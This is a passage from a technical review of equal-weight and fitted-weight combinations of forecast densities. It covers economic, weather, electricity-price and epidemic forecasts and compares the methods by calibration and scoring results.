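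In Gneiting and Ranjan's simulations, and in Knüppel and Krüger's normal case, the forecasters also know the exact distribution of everything they cannot see. The component densities are therefore calibrated by design, whereas those from the regional electricity models may be far too narrow. We can simulate the effect of averaging calibrated or overly narrow densities, but we can only find out which kind the regional models produce by comparing their past forecasts with outcomes.

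## Tests on past economic forecasts

Equal-weight mixtures have had uneven results in tests on past inflation and output growth. A mixture of 18 forecasters' predictions of euro-area inflation scored better than any one forecaster's. But in British and American data, a single component or a mixture with fitted weights was often better calibrated than the equal-weight mixture, largely because the economy had become steadier while many component densities were still too wide.

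### Two institutions and a benchmark

During the 1990s, the Bank of England and the National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR) both published density forecasts of British inflation a year ahead. *“Optimal” combination of density forecasts* (Hall and Mitchell, 2004) combined these with a benchmark, a normal density centred on the inflation rate five quarters earlier. The forecasts were for inflation in the 42 quarters from the start of 1994 to mid-2004.

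Hall and Mitchell chose the weights that minimized the Anderson–Darling statistic, which measures the distance between the observed PIT values and a uniform distribution, with extra emphasis on the tails. A value above 2.5 means calibration is rejected at the 5% level.

| Forecasts | Bank of England | NIESR | Benchmark | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 42, weights fitted with hindsight | 1.72 | 3.35 | 2.55 | 2.18 | 0.72 |
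| Last 27, weights fitted to earlier outcomes | 0.68 | 4.18 | 1.76 | 1.43 | 0.53 |

In both rows the equal-weight mixture did better than NIESR and the benchmark but worse than the Bank of England alone. An equal-weight mixture of just the two institutions' densities had a statistic of 3.81 over the full sample, which is worse than either institution's own. NIESR's densities were too wide because NIESR based their width on its forecast errors since 1982, and inflation was much more volatile early in that period. In 2002 it began using only errors since 1993, and its densities became narrower.

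With hindsight, the best weights were 27% for the Bank of England, 73% for the benchmark and zero for NIESR. Fitted weights also came first on the last 27 forecasts, but they beat the Bank of England only narrowly, and Hall and Mitchell had chosen them to minimise the same statistic they used to compare the forecasts. The comparison measures calibration rather than accuracy, because it includes no log score or CRPS. Their 2007 article, *Combining density forecasts*, uses the log-score weights described earlier.

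### After the Great Moderation

American models had the same problem as NIESR's, on a larger scale. In the mid-1980s, US output growth and inflation became much steadier, a change economists call the Great Moderation. A model fitted to all the data since 1955 still treated the volatility of the 1970s as normal.

Jore, Mitchell and Vahey (2008), in *Combining Forecast Densities from VARs with Uncertain Instabilities*, forecast US output growth, inflation and a short-term interest rate with 68 models. Some were autoregressions, which predict a variable from its own past, and the rest were vector autoregressions, which also use the past of the other variables. Jore and colleagues fitted some models to all available data and others to a rolling window, typically the last 40 or 60 quarters. They used real-time data, the figures forecasters had at the time, before later revisions. Every model produced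 a normal density.

Jore and colleagues compared equal weights on all 68 models with recursive weights, which follow Bayesian updating. Smith and Shively cite the 2010 published version of the study as a source of alternative weights. The table gives Anderson–Darling statistics for 1985 to 2005, during the Great Moderation. The two single models are autoregressions on the previous two quarters.

| Target | All-data autoregression | Rolling autoregression | Equal weights | Recursive weights |
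|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth, current quarter | 7.88 | 1.44 | 5.85 | 2.51 |
| Output growth, four quarters later | 7.08 | 0.81 | 5.44 | 2.86 |
| Inflation, current quarter | 2.62 | 1.23 | 2.08 | 1.32 |
| Inflation, four quarters later | 8.21 | 4.10 | 5.61 | 0.77 |
| Interest rate, current quarter | 10.37 | 4.67 | 7.66 | 4.47 |
| Interest rate, four quarters later | 8.15 | 30.97 | 8.81 | 4.39 |

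Recursive weights were better calibrated than equal weights in all six rows because they moved toward rolling models, which had more than 99% of the weight for current-quarter output growth by the end of 2005. Equal weights are fixed and could not move this way. The practical effect was clear in an equal-weight pair of all-data models that had worked well for single-number forecasts. For most of the last ten years, the pair gave a 10% to 20% probability that output would fall in the quarter, but output fell in only one of those 40 quarters.

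The table also supports the simpler remedy of discarding old data. In three of the six rows, the rolling autoregression alone was better calibrated than the recursive weights, so much of the weights' advantage may come from dropping older observations. Relying on that one model would have been risky, though, because it had by far the worst result for interest rates four quarters ahead.

For 1970 to 1984, by contrast, equal weights had the lower statistic in four of the six comparisons, and the gap was large for current-quarter inflation, at 1.52 against 5.34. Jore and colleagues write that recursive weights outperform equal weights on the log score by construction, but they do not report average log scores for the combinations. The claim also does not hold in general, since equal weights easily beat Bayesian updating in the earlier example of two models that were accurate on alternate days.

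More flexible weights may avoid this weakness. Wu and Griffin describe work from 2016 in which Del Negro and colleagues let the weights of a linear pool drift over time. These pools outperformed equal weights, the best fixed weights and Bayesian model averaging in real-time forecasting.

### Forecasters who were too confident

The models' predictive densities were too wide after 1985, but those of human forecasters can be too narrow. Diebold, Shin and Zhang (2023), in *On the aggregation of probability assessments*, studied the European Central Bank's quarterly survey, in which professional forecasters assign probabilities to ranges of euro-area inflation over the next year, such as 1.5% to 2%. They scored the forecasts made from 2001 to 2019 by 18 forecasters who rarely missed a survey.

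Besides equal weights, they tested non-negative weights fitted to the log scores of the previous 20 quarters. They also tested choosing, each quarter, the four forecasters whose equal-weight average would have scored best so far, and using that group for the next forecast.

| Forecast | Average log score |
|---|---|
| Best group of four, equal weights | −1.87 |
| Fitted weights | −1.88 |
| All 18 forecasters, equal weights | −1.98 |
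| Best individual, identified with hindsight | −2.02 |
| Median individual | −2.17 |
| Worst individual | −2.56 |

This study is the most favourable to equal weights of those covered here. The equal-weight average of all 18 densities scored better than the single forecaster who turned out best. Fitted weights scored 0.10 higher still, meaning they gave about 10% more probability to the range inflation landed in during a typical quarter. They used only 3.5 forecasters on average and weighted them similarly. The two best methods therefore differed from the full average mainly by leaving out most forecasters, and the choice of whom to include seems to have mattered more than the exact weights.

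Part of the advantage of the fitted weights and selected groups may come from an imaginary 19th forecaster that only they could include. Diebold and colleagues added this forecaster, which always gives each of the 11 ranges the same probability. Its log score would be −2.40 every quarter, better than the worst professional's average.

They also had to repair the data. If a forecaster had given zero probability to the range that occurred, they replaced the zero with 1%, because the log score would otherwise be minus infinity. They filled in missing forecasts with averages from forecasters who had similar past scores. Replacing the zeros limits the penalty for extreme overconfidence, which probably makes some individual forecasters look better than they were.

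The PIT histograms show two problems with the equal-weight average. Before the 2008 recession, inflation fell too often in the upper part of the distribution, so the forecasts were too low. From the recession onward, the histogram was closer to a U shape, so the average was too narrow, even though it included all the disagreement between forecasters. The earlier variance formula implies that the forecasters understated their variance by more than twice the expected disagreement. The fitted methods helped by moving probability from the centre to the tails, whereas the corrections designed for calibrated components would have made the average even narrower.

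Diebold and colleagues also present forecasts of real interest rates, the nominal rate minus expected inflation. Each of these densities is the inflation density reversed and shifted, so it has the same log score and does not provide a second test.

### Correcting the width

The corrections were more likely to help with statistical models of US inflation. Knüppel and Krüger combined two models of quarterly inflation over 170 quarters, from 1976 to 2018. One takes its mean from a survey of professional forecasters and estimates how volatile the survey's errors are. The other uses only past inflation and lets its level and volatility change gradually. Both models' predicted variances were larger than their actual squared errors, especially the second model's, so averaging could only widen densities that were already too wide.

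The table gives average log scores with equal weights. The centered pool removes the disagreement, and the spread-adjusted versions also rescale the components using past outcomes. Bold marks the best score at each horizon.

| Quarters ahead | Linear pool | Centered pool | Spread-adjusted pool | Centered and spread-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **−1.391** | −1.396 | −1.399 | −1.406 |
| 2 | −1.502 | −1.498 | **−1.496** | −1.498 |
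| 3 | −1.534 | −1.521 | −1.504 | **−1.495** |
| 4 | −1.589 | −1.576 | −1.569 | **−1.560** |
| 5 | −1.669 | −1.656 | −1.650 | **−1.641** |

Removing the disagreement raised the score by 0.013 at horizons of three to five quarters. The improvement was statistically significant but small, equivalent to a density about 1% higher at the outcome. One quarter ahead, the ordinary mixture scored slightly better, but the difference was not significant.

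The choice of model mattered more at the shortest horizon, where the survey-based model alone scored better than any mixture of the two, and a weight of about 95% on it gave the most accurate mean. Five quarters ahead, the best weight for the mean was about 60%, so equal weights were nearly right. But for the whole density at that horizon, the linear pool still scored best with almost all the weight on the survey-based model, because equal weights added too much variance.

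Wu and Griffin applied their changing corrections to a pool of four US inflation models, with data from 1961 to 2014. The pool's weights were based on past performance, so these results concern the correction, not equal weights. The uncorrected pool tended to forecast inflation too high and failed three of four tests of uniformity. With any of the six corrections, it passed all four. Accuracy improved much less. The best correction, a fixed beta curve, raised the average log score by 0.032, which was not significant, while a fixed spline lowered it by 0.045. The clearest gains were in the 95% intervals, where a score that penalises both wide intervals and outcomes outside them improved by about 9% with the changing beta curve.

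The benefit also depended on the period. Over a shorter test of 100 quarters, the fixed spline reduced the pool's log score by 0.133, a significant loss. A version of Bayesian predictive synthesis scored 0.09 better than the uncorrected pool over the same quarters.

For monthly returns on nine currencies against the dollar, the pool of 32 models was already close to calibrated. No correction significantly improved its log score, and a few significantly reduced it. In theory, a pool of calibrated densities is too wide because disagreement among the forecasts adds to its variance. But Knüppel and Krüger point out that when returns are nearly unpredictable, as in stock markets, all models forecast roughly the long-run average. Disagreement then adds almost nothing to the variance.

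### Ensembles from categories of prices

The closest economic parallel to Smith and Shively's regional models is a set of models built on spending categories instead of regions. In *Forecast Densities for Economic Aggregates from Disaggregate Ensembles*, Ravazzolo and Vahey (2010) forecast total US consumer price inflation one quarter ahead with 11 models, each using the price history of a single category, such as motor vehicles, housing or medical care.

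The reason given for keeping the categories apart would also apply to regions. A regression for total inflation could include or leave out each category, so ten categories with one lag each allow 1,024 regressions. With two lags each, there are more than a million. An ensemble of small models avoids choosing among them, but it never uses what two categories together imply about inflation.

Each component starts as a density for inflation in its own category. Ravazzolo and Vahey then shift it by the average gap between total inflation and the category forecast over the previous 20 quarters. For example, if a model's forecasts of medical inflation have averaged one percentage point above actual total inflation, they move its whole density down by one point. They weight each component by one divided by its average CRPS.

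These weights stay much closer to equality than recursive log-score weights do. If 15 components had an average CRPS of 0.4 and one had 0.2, the best would get a weight of 11.8%, compared with 6.25% under equal weights. Ravazzolo and Vahey also considered using the shares of consumer spending as weights, but argued that a category's importance in the index does not indicate how well its model forecasts the total. By the same reasoning, the Tasmanian model's forecasting record would be a better guide to its weight than Tasmania's small share of generating capacity.

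The ensemble predicted inflation from 1997 to early 2008 better than two models fitted directly to total inflation. In a December 2010 revision, Ravazzolo and Vahey used 16 categories and simpler component models, and the ensemble again beat two models of total inflation over 1990 to 2009. The results suggest that partial models can be useful when combined. They do not isolate the effect of the weights, because neither test compared the ensemble with an equal-weight mixture of the same components.

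The parallel with electricity also has a limit. The shift corrects the centre of each density but not its width, which still describes a single category. Ravazzolo and Vahey illustrate the problem with two categories that each make up half the index and follow the same process, with an error variance of $\Psi$. If the errors are independent, total inflation has an error variance of

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^2\Psi+\left(\tfrac12\right)^2\Psi=\tfrac12\Psi,$$

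but a mixture of the two densities has a variance of at least $\Psi$. With 16 equal categories, the correct variance would be only $\Psi/16$. Real categories move together to some extent, so the gap would be smaller.

Smith and Shively's components do not have this fault, since they fitted every regression to the price it forecasts. For inflation, a forecaster can simulate all the categories jointly and add them up with their index weights, which gives a density for the total that uses every category. Central banks commonly do this for single-number forecasts. The same method does not work for the regional electricity models, because the regional prices do not add up to a single total and the price in Victoria is not a weighted sum of anything that the other four models forecast.

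### Disagreement in surveys as a measure of uncertainty

Many surveys ask forecasters only for single numbers, which leaves disagreement between them as a stand-in for uncertainty. Lahiri and Sheng set out in 2010 when this should work. Part of each forecaster's error comes from events that nobody foresaw, and the rest is individual. Disagreement reflects only the individual part, so

$$\text{uncertainty}=\text{disagreement}+\text{variance of the shared shocks}.$$

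If the individual errors have a variance of 0.2 and the shared shocks a variance of 1, total uncertainty is 1.2. If the variance of the shared shocks doubles, total uncertainty rises to 2.2, but disagreement remains at 0.2. Lahiri and Sheng concluded that disagreement is a reliable measure of uncertainty only if conditions are stable and the forecast horizon is not too long, and their evidence from a US survey supported this.

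Rich and Tracy compared disagreement among US forecasters with the uncertainty the forecasters stated in their own inflation densities. They found only mixed support for using disagreement as a substitute for uncertainty. This is compatible with the finding that disagreement works only in stable conditions, since such a measure should give mixed results over a period that includes both calm and turbulent years.

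In Knüppel and Krüger's data, the value of disagreement depended on the weights, much as their theory predicts. One quarter ahead, equal weights were far from the best ones, and including disagreement made the pool's variance a better predictor of its squared errors. Five quarters ahead, equal weights were nearly the best ones for the mean, and including disagreement made little difference. Some of the apparent benefit of including disagreement one quarter ahead therefore came from giving the weaker model half the weight.

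Clements proposed in 2018 omitting disagreement when combining survey densities. What remains is the average variance, which is the uncertainty of a forecaster picked at random. Doing so would have made the combined density of the overconfident euro-area forecasters even narrower, so it is a poor general rule for surveys.

### How much the records can show

Even decades of quarterly data contain few independent outcomes. A forecast of inflation over the coming year shares three quarters with the next forecast, so one surprise affects several scores in a row. The third column of the table gives a rough count of separate periods, which is the number of forecasts divided by the length of the horizon.

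| Study | Forecasts scored and horizon | Separate periods | Equal weights compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and Mitchell | 27, five quarters ahead | 5 | every component, fitted weights |
| Jore and colleagues, 1985–2005 | 84, up to five quarters ahead | 17 to 84 | selected components, recursive weights |
| Diebold and colleagues | 75, one year ahead | 19 | every component, fitted weights |
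| Knüppel and Krüger | 170, up to five quarters ahead | 33 to 170 | both components, all other fixed weights |

The British comparison therefore depends on about five separate periods, and its first weights were fitted to only about ten overlapping outcomes. The usual critical value of 2.5 for the Anderson–Darling statistic assumes independent PIT values. With overlapping forecasts, a test using this value can reject calibration too often, so differences between the statistics are a safer guide than whether one of them exceeds 2.5.

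Data revisions also complicate these tests. Jore and colleagues scored forecasts against the second published estimate of each quarter and had to wait an extra quarter before using it to update the weights. Knüppel and Krüger used first releases. Ravazzolo and Vahey knew of no real-time figures for the spending categories and used revised ones, so their models had somewhat better information than a forecaster would have had at the time. This could favour the ensemble over the models of total inflation if revisions to the categories were informative.

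The ranking can also depend on the period, as the results before and after 1985 show. None of the inflation tests includes the surge of 2021 and 2022. The latest outcome that Diebold and colleagues used is from June 2020, and their highest range was "above 4%". These tests therefore provide little evidence of how equal weights perform when inflation moves far outside recent experience, which is the economic situation most like a spike in electricity prices.

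## Tests on past weather and electricity price forecasts

Weather and electricity forecasters get new outcomes every day, so their tests contain many more cases than tests of economic forecasts. In most of these tests the pool scored better than its best component, even where its density was clearly too wide. The gain was large when the components differed a lot and close to zero when they were nearly the same. None of the tests measures the calibration of Smith and Shively's regional mixture, and we would learn little from the usual scores about how well it predicts price spikes.

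### Eight temperature forecasts for Seattle

Gneiting and Ranjan compared pools on two-day-ahead forecasts of the daily maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport. The forecasts came from the University of Washington's ensemble, a set of eight runs of a numerical weather model, each starting from a different estimate of the state of the atmosphere. These estimates came from weather centres in the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, Taiwan and Britain.

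Each run gives a single temperature. Gneiting and Ranjan turned it into a normal density by correcting its bias and estimating the size of its errors from 500 days in 2006 and 2007. They fitted the pools to the same days and tested the densities and the pools on 559 later days, up to June 2009.

| Forecast | PIT variance (calibrated: 0.083) | Typical stated standard deviation (degrees) | Log score |
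|---|---|---|---|
| Eight components | 0.067 to 0.074 | 1.96 to 2.21 | −2.172 to −2.041 |
| Linear pool | 0.057 | 2.15 | −2.010 |
| Spread-adjusted pool | 0.070 | 1.79 | −1.961 |
| Beta-transformed pool | 0.072 | 1.77 | −1.960 |
| Jointly fitted mixture | 0.070 | 1.80 | −1.963 |

The eight component densities were slightly too wide in the test period, and their linear pool was much too wide. The pool still beat all eight, including the best one by 0.031. Correcting the pool's width gained another 0.05.

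The jointly fitted mixture in the last row is also a linear pool of eight normal densities, but its weights and common standard deviation are estimated together, without fitting the components first. The estimated standard deviation was 1.57 degrees, 20% to 29% below those of the separate densities. A plain mixture can therefore have a suitable width if the forecaster fits its components for use in a mixture. Smith and Shively fitted each supply model on its own, without this adjustment.

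The linear pool's fitted weights were far from equal. Two of the runs used starting conditions from the same American centre, and their forecasts were highly correlated. One got 39% of the weight and the other got none, whereas equal weights would have counted that centre twice.

### Why raw ensembles behave differently

Raw weather ensembles are usually too narrow, while the pool of fitted densities in Seattle was too wide. The variance formula explains both results. A single run, treated as a density, has zero variance, so the variance of an equal-weight mixture of runs comes only from the disagreement between them. A fitted density already includes the typical size of the forecast error, and pooling adds the disagreement between forecasts to it.

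In the Seattle figures, the component variances average 3.95 with the fitted weights, and the pool's variance is $2.15^2\approx4.62$, so the disagreement is about 0.67. If the component variances are right, the error variance of the pool's mean is roughly $3.95-0.67=3.28$.

| What the forecaster pools | Stated variance | Actual error variance | Outcomes inside the central 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
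| Bias-corrected runs, as single numbers | 0.67 | 3.28 | about 44% |
| Fitted normal densities | 4.62 | 3.28 | about 87% |

The last column treats both pools as normal. Pooling improves the calibration of the raw runs by giving them some width, but calibrating them properly would take about five times as much variance. The fitted densities would need less variance than they had before pooling. So even if averaging improves a raw ensemble, it may not improve densities that a statistical model has already given a realistic width. Smith and Shively's component densities also come from statistical models, but nobody has checked whether their widths were realistic.

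### Two shapes for the same ensemble

Baran and Lerch (2017), in *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts*, pooled densities that were based on the same information and differed only in shape. For wind speed, one component was a normal distribution cut off at zero and the other was log-normal, which has a heavier upper tail. For precipitation, they used two other skewed distributions that both allow a positive probability of no rain. They fitted the components and the pools to data from the previous 30 to 70 days.

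They tested each pair on two ensembles, one American and one Hungarian. The American ensemble was again the University of Washington's, with 20,448 precipitation forecasts and 27,481 wind forecasts for 2008. The Hungarian ensemble covered ten cities, with about nine months of wind forecasts and two months of precipitation forecasts. The table gives the average CRPS, in metres per second for wind and millimetres for precipitation.

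| Forecast | Wind, US | Wind, Hungary | Precipitation, US | Precipitation, Hungary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.353 | 0.804 | 2.884 | 0.269 |
| Better component | 1.113 | 0.735 | 2.198 | 0.258 |
| Worse component | 1.114 | 0.740 | 2.227 | 0.264 |
| Linear pool | 1.111 | 0.735 | 2.189 | 0.259 |
| Spread-adjusted pool | 1.111 | 0.737 | 2.190 | 0.263 |
| Beta-transformed pool | 1.110 | 0.738 | 2.184 | 0.261 |
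| Jointly fitted mixture | 1.100 | 0.731 | not tested | not tested |

Turning the raw ensemble into a density improved the score for American wind forecasts by 18%, and pooling two such densities added 0.2%. By the CRPS identity, the pool's gain over the average score of its components equals the disagreement between them. The gain from pooling was small because both densities were fitted to the same eight runs and hardly differed.

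Because the components disagreed little, pooling also added little excess width. For American wind speeds, the truncated normal predicted high winds too often and the log-normal predicted low winds too often. These errors offset each other in the pool, so its PIT histogram was close to flat. Gneiting and Ranjan's theorem does not rule this out, since neither component was calibrated.

In Hungary, no pool beat the better component, and the corrected pools did worse than the plain one. Baran and Lerch suspect overfitting, because ten cities provide few cases for estimating the extra parameters. The jointly fitted mixture had the best wind score in both places. This agrees with Zischke and colleagues' finding that fitting the components separately matters more than errors in the weights.

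### The first hard freeze

None of these weather tests includes equal weights, but Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025) do include them in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*. They forecast the date of the first hard freeze after 1 October (the first day with a mean temperature below 0 °C) at 103 places in Norway and neighbouring areas from 1999 to 2018.

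Cunen and colleagues use two forecasts of the freeze date. The seasonal forecast has about 150 runs from five weather centres and covers 1 September to the end of December. The subseasonal forecast starts later, on 30 September, but has only 11 runs and stops in mid-November. If a run has not reached a freeze by then, its freeze date is known only to be later. They handle these incomplete dates with methods from survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who outlive a study, and fit a log-normal density to each ensemble.

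They fitted the weights separately for each place, using the other 19 years. The score is equivalent to the CRPS, so lower is better. For the middle column, they first adjusted the temperatures to match the local mean and variability.

| Forecast | Adjusted temperatures | Raw temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| Past freeze dates only | 0.0753 | 0.0753 |
| Seasonal | 0.0748 | 0.0941 |
| Subseasonal | 0.0854 | 0.1239 |
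| Equal-weight mixture | 0.0747 | 0.0918 |
| Linear pool, fitted weight | **0.0723** | 0.0837 |
| Beta-transformed pool | 0.0760 | **0.0745** |
| All runs merged into one ensemble | 0.0739 | 0.0912 |

With adjusted temperatures, the equal-weight mixture beat the seasonal forecast by 0.0001, the smallest margin the table can show. The two components' scores average 0.0801. Disagreement between the components made the mixture 0.0054 better than that average, while the seasonal forecast alone was 0.0053 better. The gain from disagreement was just enough to make up for giving half the weight to the weaker source.

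Fitting one weight per place improved the score by a further 3%, even though the 19-year record was shorter than simulations of the combination puzzle suggest is safe. In Cunen and colleagues' own simulations, every method scored worse than the better source alone when the sources were unequal and the record was 20 years long. The fitted weights probably helped here because the better source depended on the place, which equal weights cannot reflect. On the coast, the first freeze often comes after the subseasonal forecast has ended, so the seasonal forecast got most of the weight. In the north and far inland, the freeze comes early and the newer subseasonal forecast was more useful.

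The beta-transformed pool has two more parameters than the linear pool. It did worse than past freeze dates alone with adjusted temperatures, but had the best score with raw temperatures. There it was 11% better than the linear pool with a fitted weight, because it could correct biases that no choice of weights removes, but only 1% better than past freeze dates alone. Equal weights with raw temperatures were 22% worse than past freeze dates alone.

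The 2,060 combinations of place and year cover only 20 autumns, and neighbouring places share their weather, so the combinations provide much less independent evidence than 2,060 separate cases would.

### Averaging probabilities or quantiles of German prices

In *Distributional neural networks for electricity price forecasting*, Marcjasz, Narajewski and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test of equal-weight mixtures on electricity prices. They forecast prices in Germany's day-ahead auction, which sets all 24 hourly prices for the next day at once. The test covered 554 days, from 27 June 2019 to the end of 2020.

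The neural networks used by Marcjasz and colleagues output the parameters of a price distribution instead of a single price. One group of networks used normal distributions, and the other used Johnson's SU, a four-parameter family that allows skewness and heavy tails. Each group had four networks, each from a separate search for good settings, such as the number of neurons and the choice of inputs. Marcjasz and colleagues combined the four forecasts within each group with equal weights, once by averaging probabilities and once by averaging quantiles.

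For each hour of the day, they also tested whether the central 50% and 90% intervals contained the right share of prices. The accuracy score is the average loss over 99 percentiles, in euros per megawatt-hour, which is half the CRPS as defined earlier. All the German results here use that scale.

| Forecast | Score (lower is better) | Hours passing, 50% interval | Hours passing, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
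| Normal, averaged probabilities | 1.351 | 2 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| Normal, averaged quantiles | 1.348 | 13 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Johnson's SU, averaged probabilities | 1.304 | 1 of 24 | 4 of 24 |
| Johnson's SU, averaged quantiles | 1.299 | 14 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Recent price plus random past errors | 3.585 | 21 of 24 | 23 of 24 |

Mixtures and quantile averages were almost equally accurate, but the mixtures failed the interval test in most hours. The test does not show whether their intervals were too wide or too narrow. They were probably too wide, because a mixture always has a larger variance than the quantile average of the same densities, and the quantile average passed far more often.

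Coverage this poor can go with only a small loss of accuracy. Suppose that outcomes are normal and the forecast is 20% too wide, about as much as in Seattle. Its 50% interval then contains 58% of the outcomes, and with 554 days the test rejects anything outside roughly 46% to 54%. Yet the expected CRPS is less than 1% worse than that of the correct density. This fault is easy to overlook when comparing rules by CRPS alone, but a trader who relies on the intervals would notice it. The last row of the table shows the opposite case, in which the crude benchmark had the best coverage and by far the worst accuracy. Its intervals were very wide, but their width matched the spread of its errors.

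Averaging the four Johnson's SU networks clearly improved the forecasts. Separately, the networks scored between 1.374 and 1.499, with an average of 1.451. The mixture scored 1.304, which is 10% better than that average and 5% better than the best network. A forecaster could not easily have picked the best network beforehand, because the networks' errors differed by at most 2% when Marcjasz and colleagues chose the settings, but by up to 10% in the test.

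These networks had the same data and the same task, and much of their disagreement came from chance differences in the search. It makes sense to average out that kind of disagreement, so it is not surprising that quantile averaging worked well here. The German result is good evidence that a mixture of similar models is too wide, but weaker evidence that quantile averaging would suit the Australian supply models, which disagree partly because they use different information.

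### Learned weights and trading profits

Berrisch and Ziel (2023), in *Multivariate Probabilistic CRPS Learning with an Application to Day-Ahead Electricity Prices*, tested whether unequal weights could improve on equal ones for the same eight networks. They averaged only quantiles. Their method updates the weights daily according to past losses, and a network can have a different weight for each hour and each percentile.

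| Quantile average of all eight networks | Score |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.2950 |
| Learned weights, one per network | 1.2933 |
| Learned, by hour and percentile, with gradual forgetting | 1.2855 |
| The same, with smoothing across hours and percentiles | 1.2845 |
| Best single network | 1.374 |

The best version improved on equal weights by 0.8%, a statistically significant difference. Most of the improvement came from discounting old results, which suggests that the relative quality of the networks changed over time. The weights shifted noticeably in spring 2020, when the first pandemic restrictions changed demand for electricity. The learned weights mostly stayed close to equal in the tails of the distribution.

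Learning the weights did not always help. A simpler, widely used updating rule with one weight per network scored 1.3188, worse than equal weights. Always following the network with the smallest most recent loss scored 1.3752, no better than the best single network. Berrisch and Ziel compared 51 combinations of settings and updating rules on the test data, so the best score probably slightly overstates how well that combination would do on new data.

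A trading simulation can show whether an improvement of this size matters in practice. In *Combining predictive distributions of electricity prices*, Nitka and Weron (2023) simulated a trader with a two-megawatt-hour battery in the same German market. Each day the trader plans to buy in the hour with the lowest median price forecast and sell in the hour with the highest. Each order has a price limit taken from the forecast's quantiles. With 50% intervals, for example, the trader pays no more than the 75% quantile when buying and accepts no less than the 25% quantile when selling.

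Nitka and Weron built six sets of models and combined each with equal and with learned weights. The learned weights usually gave the better CRPS. Equal weights gave higher profits in all six sets with 50% intervals, in five with 60% intervals and in three with 70% intervals. Learned weights gave higher profits in all six sets with 80% and 90% intervals. An equal-weight combination yielded the highest profit in the study, 12,225 euros over the 554 days, compared with 12,138 for its counterpart with learned weights. Perfect foresight would have yielded 13,587.

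Nitka and Weron conjecture that the profit gap came from the lowest percentiles, where equal weights were more accurate, which helped when prices fell early in the pandemic. The gap was under 1% for one battery in one market, and could easily go the other way elsewhere. They did not test averaging probabilities, partly because it can add variance and produce multiple peaks, so it is unknown how much trading on the wider limits of a mixture would have earned.

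### Australian prices and rare spikes

*A probabilistic forecast methodology for volatile electricity prices* (2023), like the 2020 study by Klein, Smith and Nott, scores densities of Australian prices from models other than Smith and Shively's. It compares two ways of combining forecasts through quantile regression, which fits a separate combination for each quantile. The demanding benchmark for each quantile is the single model that did best at that quantile. One of the two methods showed the usual benefit of averaging. The study also checks the calibration of the densities by measuring the CRPS and the coverage of intervals. Neither study shows whether Smith and Shively's equal-weight mixture was too wide or too narrow.

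The German tests are also a poor guide to spikes. The best forecasts there had a mean absolute error below 4 euros, whereas Australian prices could jump from 40 dollars to 10,000. An invented example shows what such jumps do to the scores. The price is 10,000 dollars in 0.3% of half-hours and 40 dollars otherwise, and a forecast gives the spike a probability of $p$. The CRPS is then

$$9{,}960\,(1-p)^2\ \text{ if the spike occurs},\qquad 9{,}960\,p^2\ \text{ if it does not}.$$

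| Forecast | Average CRPS ($) |
|---|---|
| Never expects a spike | 29.88 |
| Always gives 0.3% | 29.79 |
| Gives 30% in the riskiest 1% of half-hours and 0% otherwise, correctly | 20.92 |

Spikes account for the entire score, but knowing how often they happen improves it by only 9 cents. A forecast scores much better only if it identifies the risky half-hours in advance. The log score is not much more sensitive to the average frequency. Forecasting a constant spike probability of 0.03% instead of 0.3% lowers it by only 0.004 per half-hour, although a retailer who believed that figure would buy a tenth of the insurance it needed.

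Scores based on a grid of quantiles can miss the problem. The German studies stop at the 99th percentile, and the Australian study tests the difference between its two methods at nine quantiles, up to 97.5%. In Smith and Shively's data, prices exceeded 500 dollars in at most 0.3% of half-hours, so on an ordinary day a correct forecast would place such spikes above both percentiles. Two forecasts that match up to the highest quantile scored would get the same score, even if one gave spikes zero probability.

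Scoring only the half-hours in which a spike occurred would not solve this, because a forecast that always predicted spikes would score best. A fairer check is to collect all the half-hours for which the forecast put the chance of a price above 500 dollars at, say, 2% to 5%, and count how many had a price that high. This requires a long record because, at a frequency of 0.3%, a region has about 53 half-hours with spikes a year, and many of them fall on the same few hot afternoons.

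## Mixtures in forecasting systems that publish in real time

Some organisations combine forecasts from many models or people and publish the result before anyone knows the outcome. In epidemic forecasting, the combined forecast has usually beaten most of its components but often not the best one, and many outcomes have fallen outside its intervals when case numbers changed quickly. Most epidemic systems average quantiles, so only part of this record concerns equal-weight mixtures.

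### What live forecasts add as evidence

A test on past data can accidentally give a forecasting method hindsight that it would not have had when publishing in real time. In February 2021, Ohio's reported COVID-19 deaths spiked, and the next week's version of the data spread those deaths over earlier dates. In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) warn that an ensemble fitted to revised data can have a substantial advantage over one fitted to the data available at the time. They selected their methods by 3 May 2021 and tested them without changes on forecasts up to March 2022.

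Models rerun after a season can also benefit from hindsight. In *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) reran the UK Health Security Agency's models after the season. Ensembles of the rerun models usually scored better than the published ensembles of the same models. The reruns used revised data and the settings the agency had reached by the end of the winter.

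The drawback of live evidence is that the set of component models keeps changing. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* uses 42 models from the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons of FluSight, the influenza forecasting project of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Only 14 of them made forecasts in both seasons. Under equal weights, the combined forecast can move when models join or leave, even if no model changes its own forecast. Suppose that nine models give the same forecast of hospital admissions and a tenth forecasts 500 more. The average is then 50 higher than the nine models' forecast, and it becomes 100 higher if five of the nine fail to submit the next week.

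### Why the COVID-19 hubs moved from means to medians

A forecast hub collects forecasts from independent teams in a common format. The US COVID-19 hub began in April 2020 and combined forecasts of weekly deaths, and later cases, up to four weeks ahead. Teams submitted 23 quantiles for deaths and seven for cases. At first, the hub took the equal-weight mean of the submitted values at each quantile level. This method is quantile averaging, not a mixture.

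The format in which teams submit forecasts can determine how those forecasts are combined. Before 2021–22, FluSight teams assigned probabilities to ranges of values, as *Mixture distributions for probabilistic forecasts of disease outbreaks* describes, and averaging those probabilities gives a linear pool. FluSight then switched to quantiles. The default command in the hubs' shared software produces a linear pool from category probabilities but a quantile average from quantiles. An organiser who changes the format for convenience may therefore remove most of the disagreement between teams from the published forecast.

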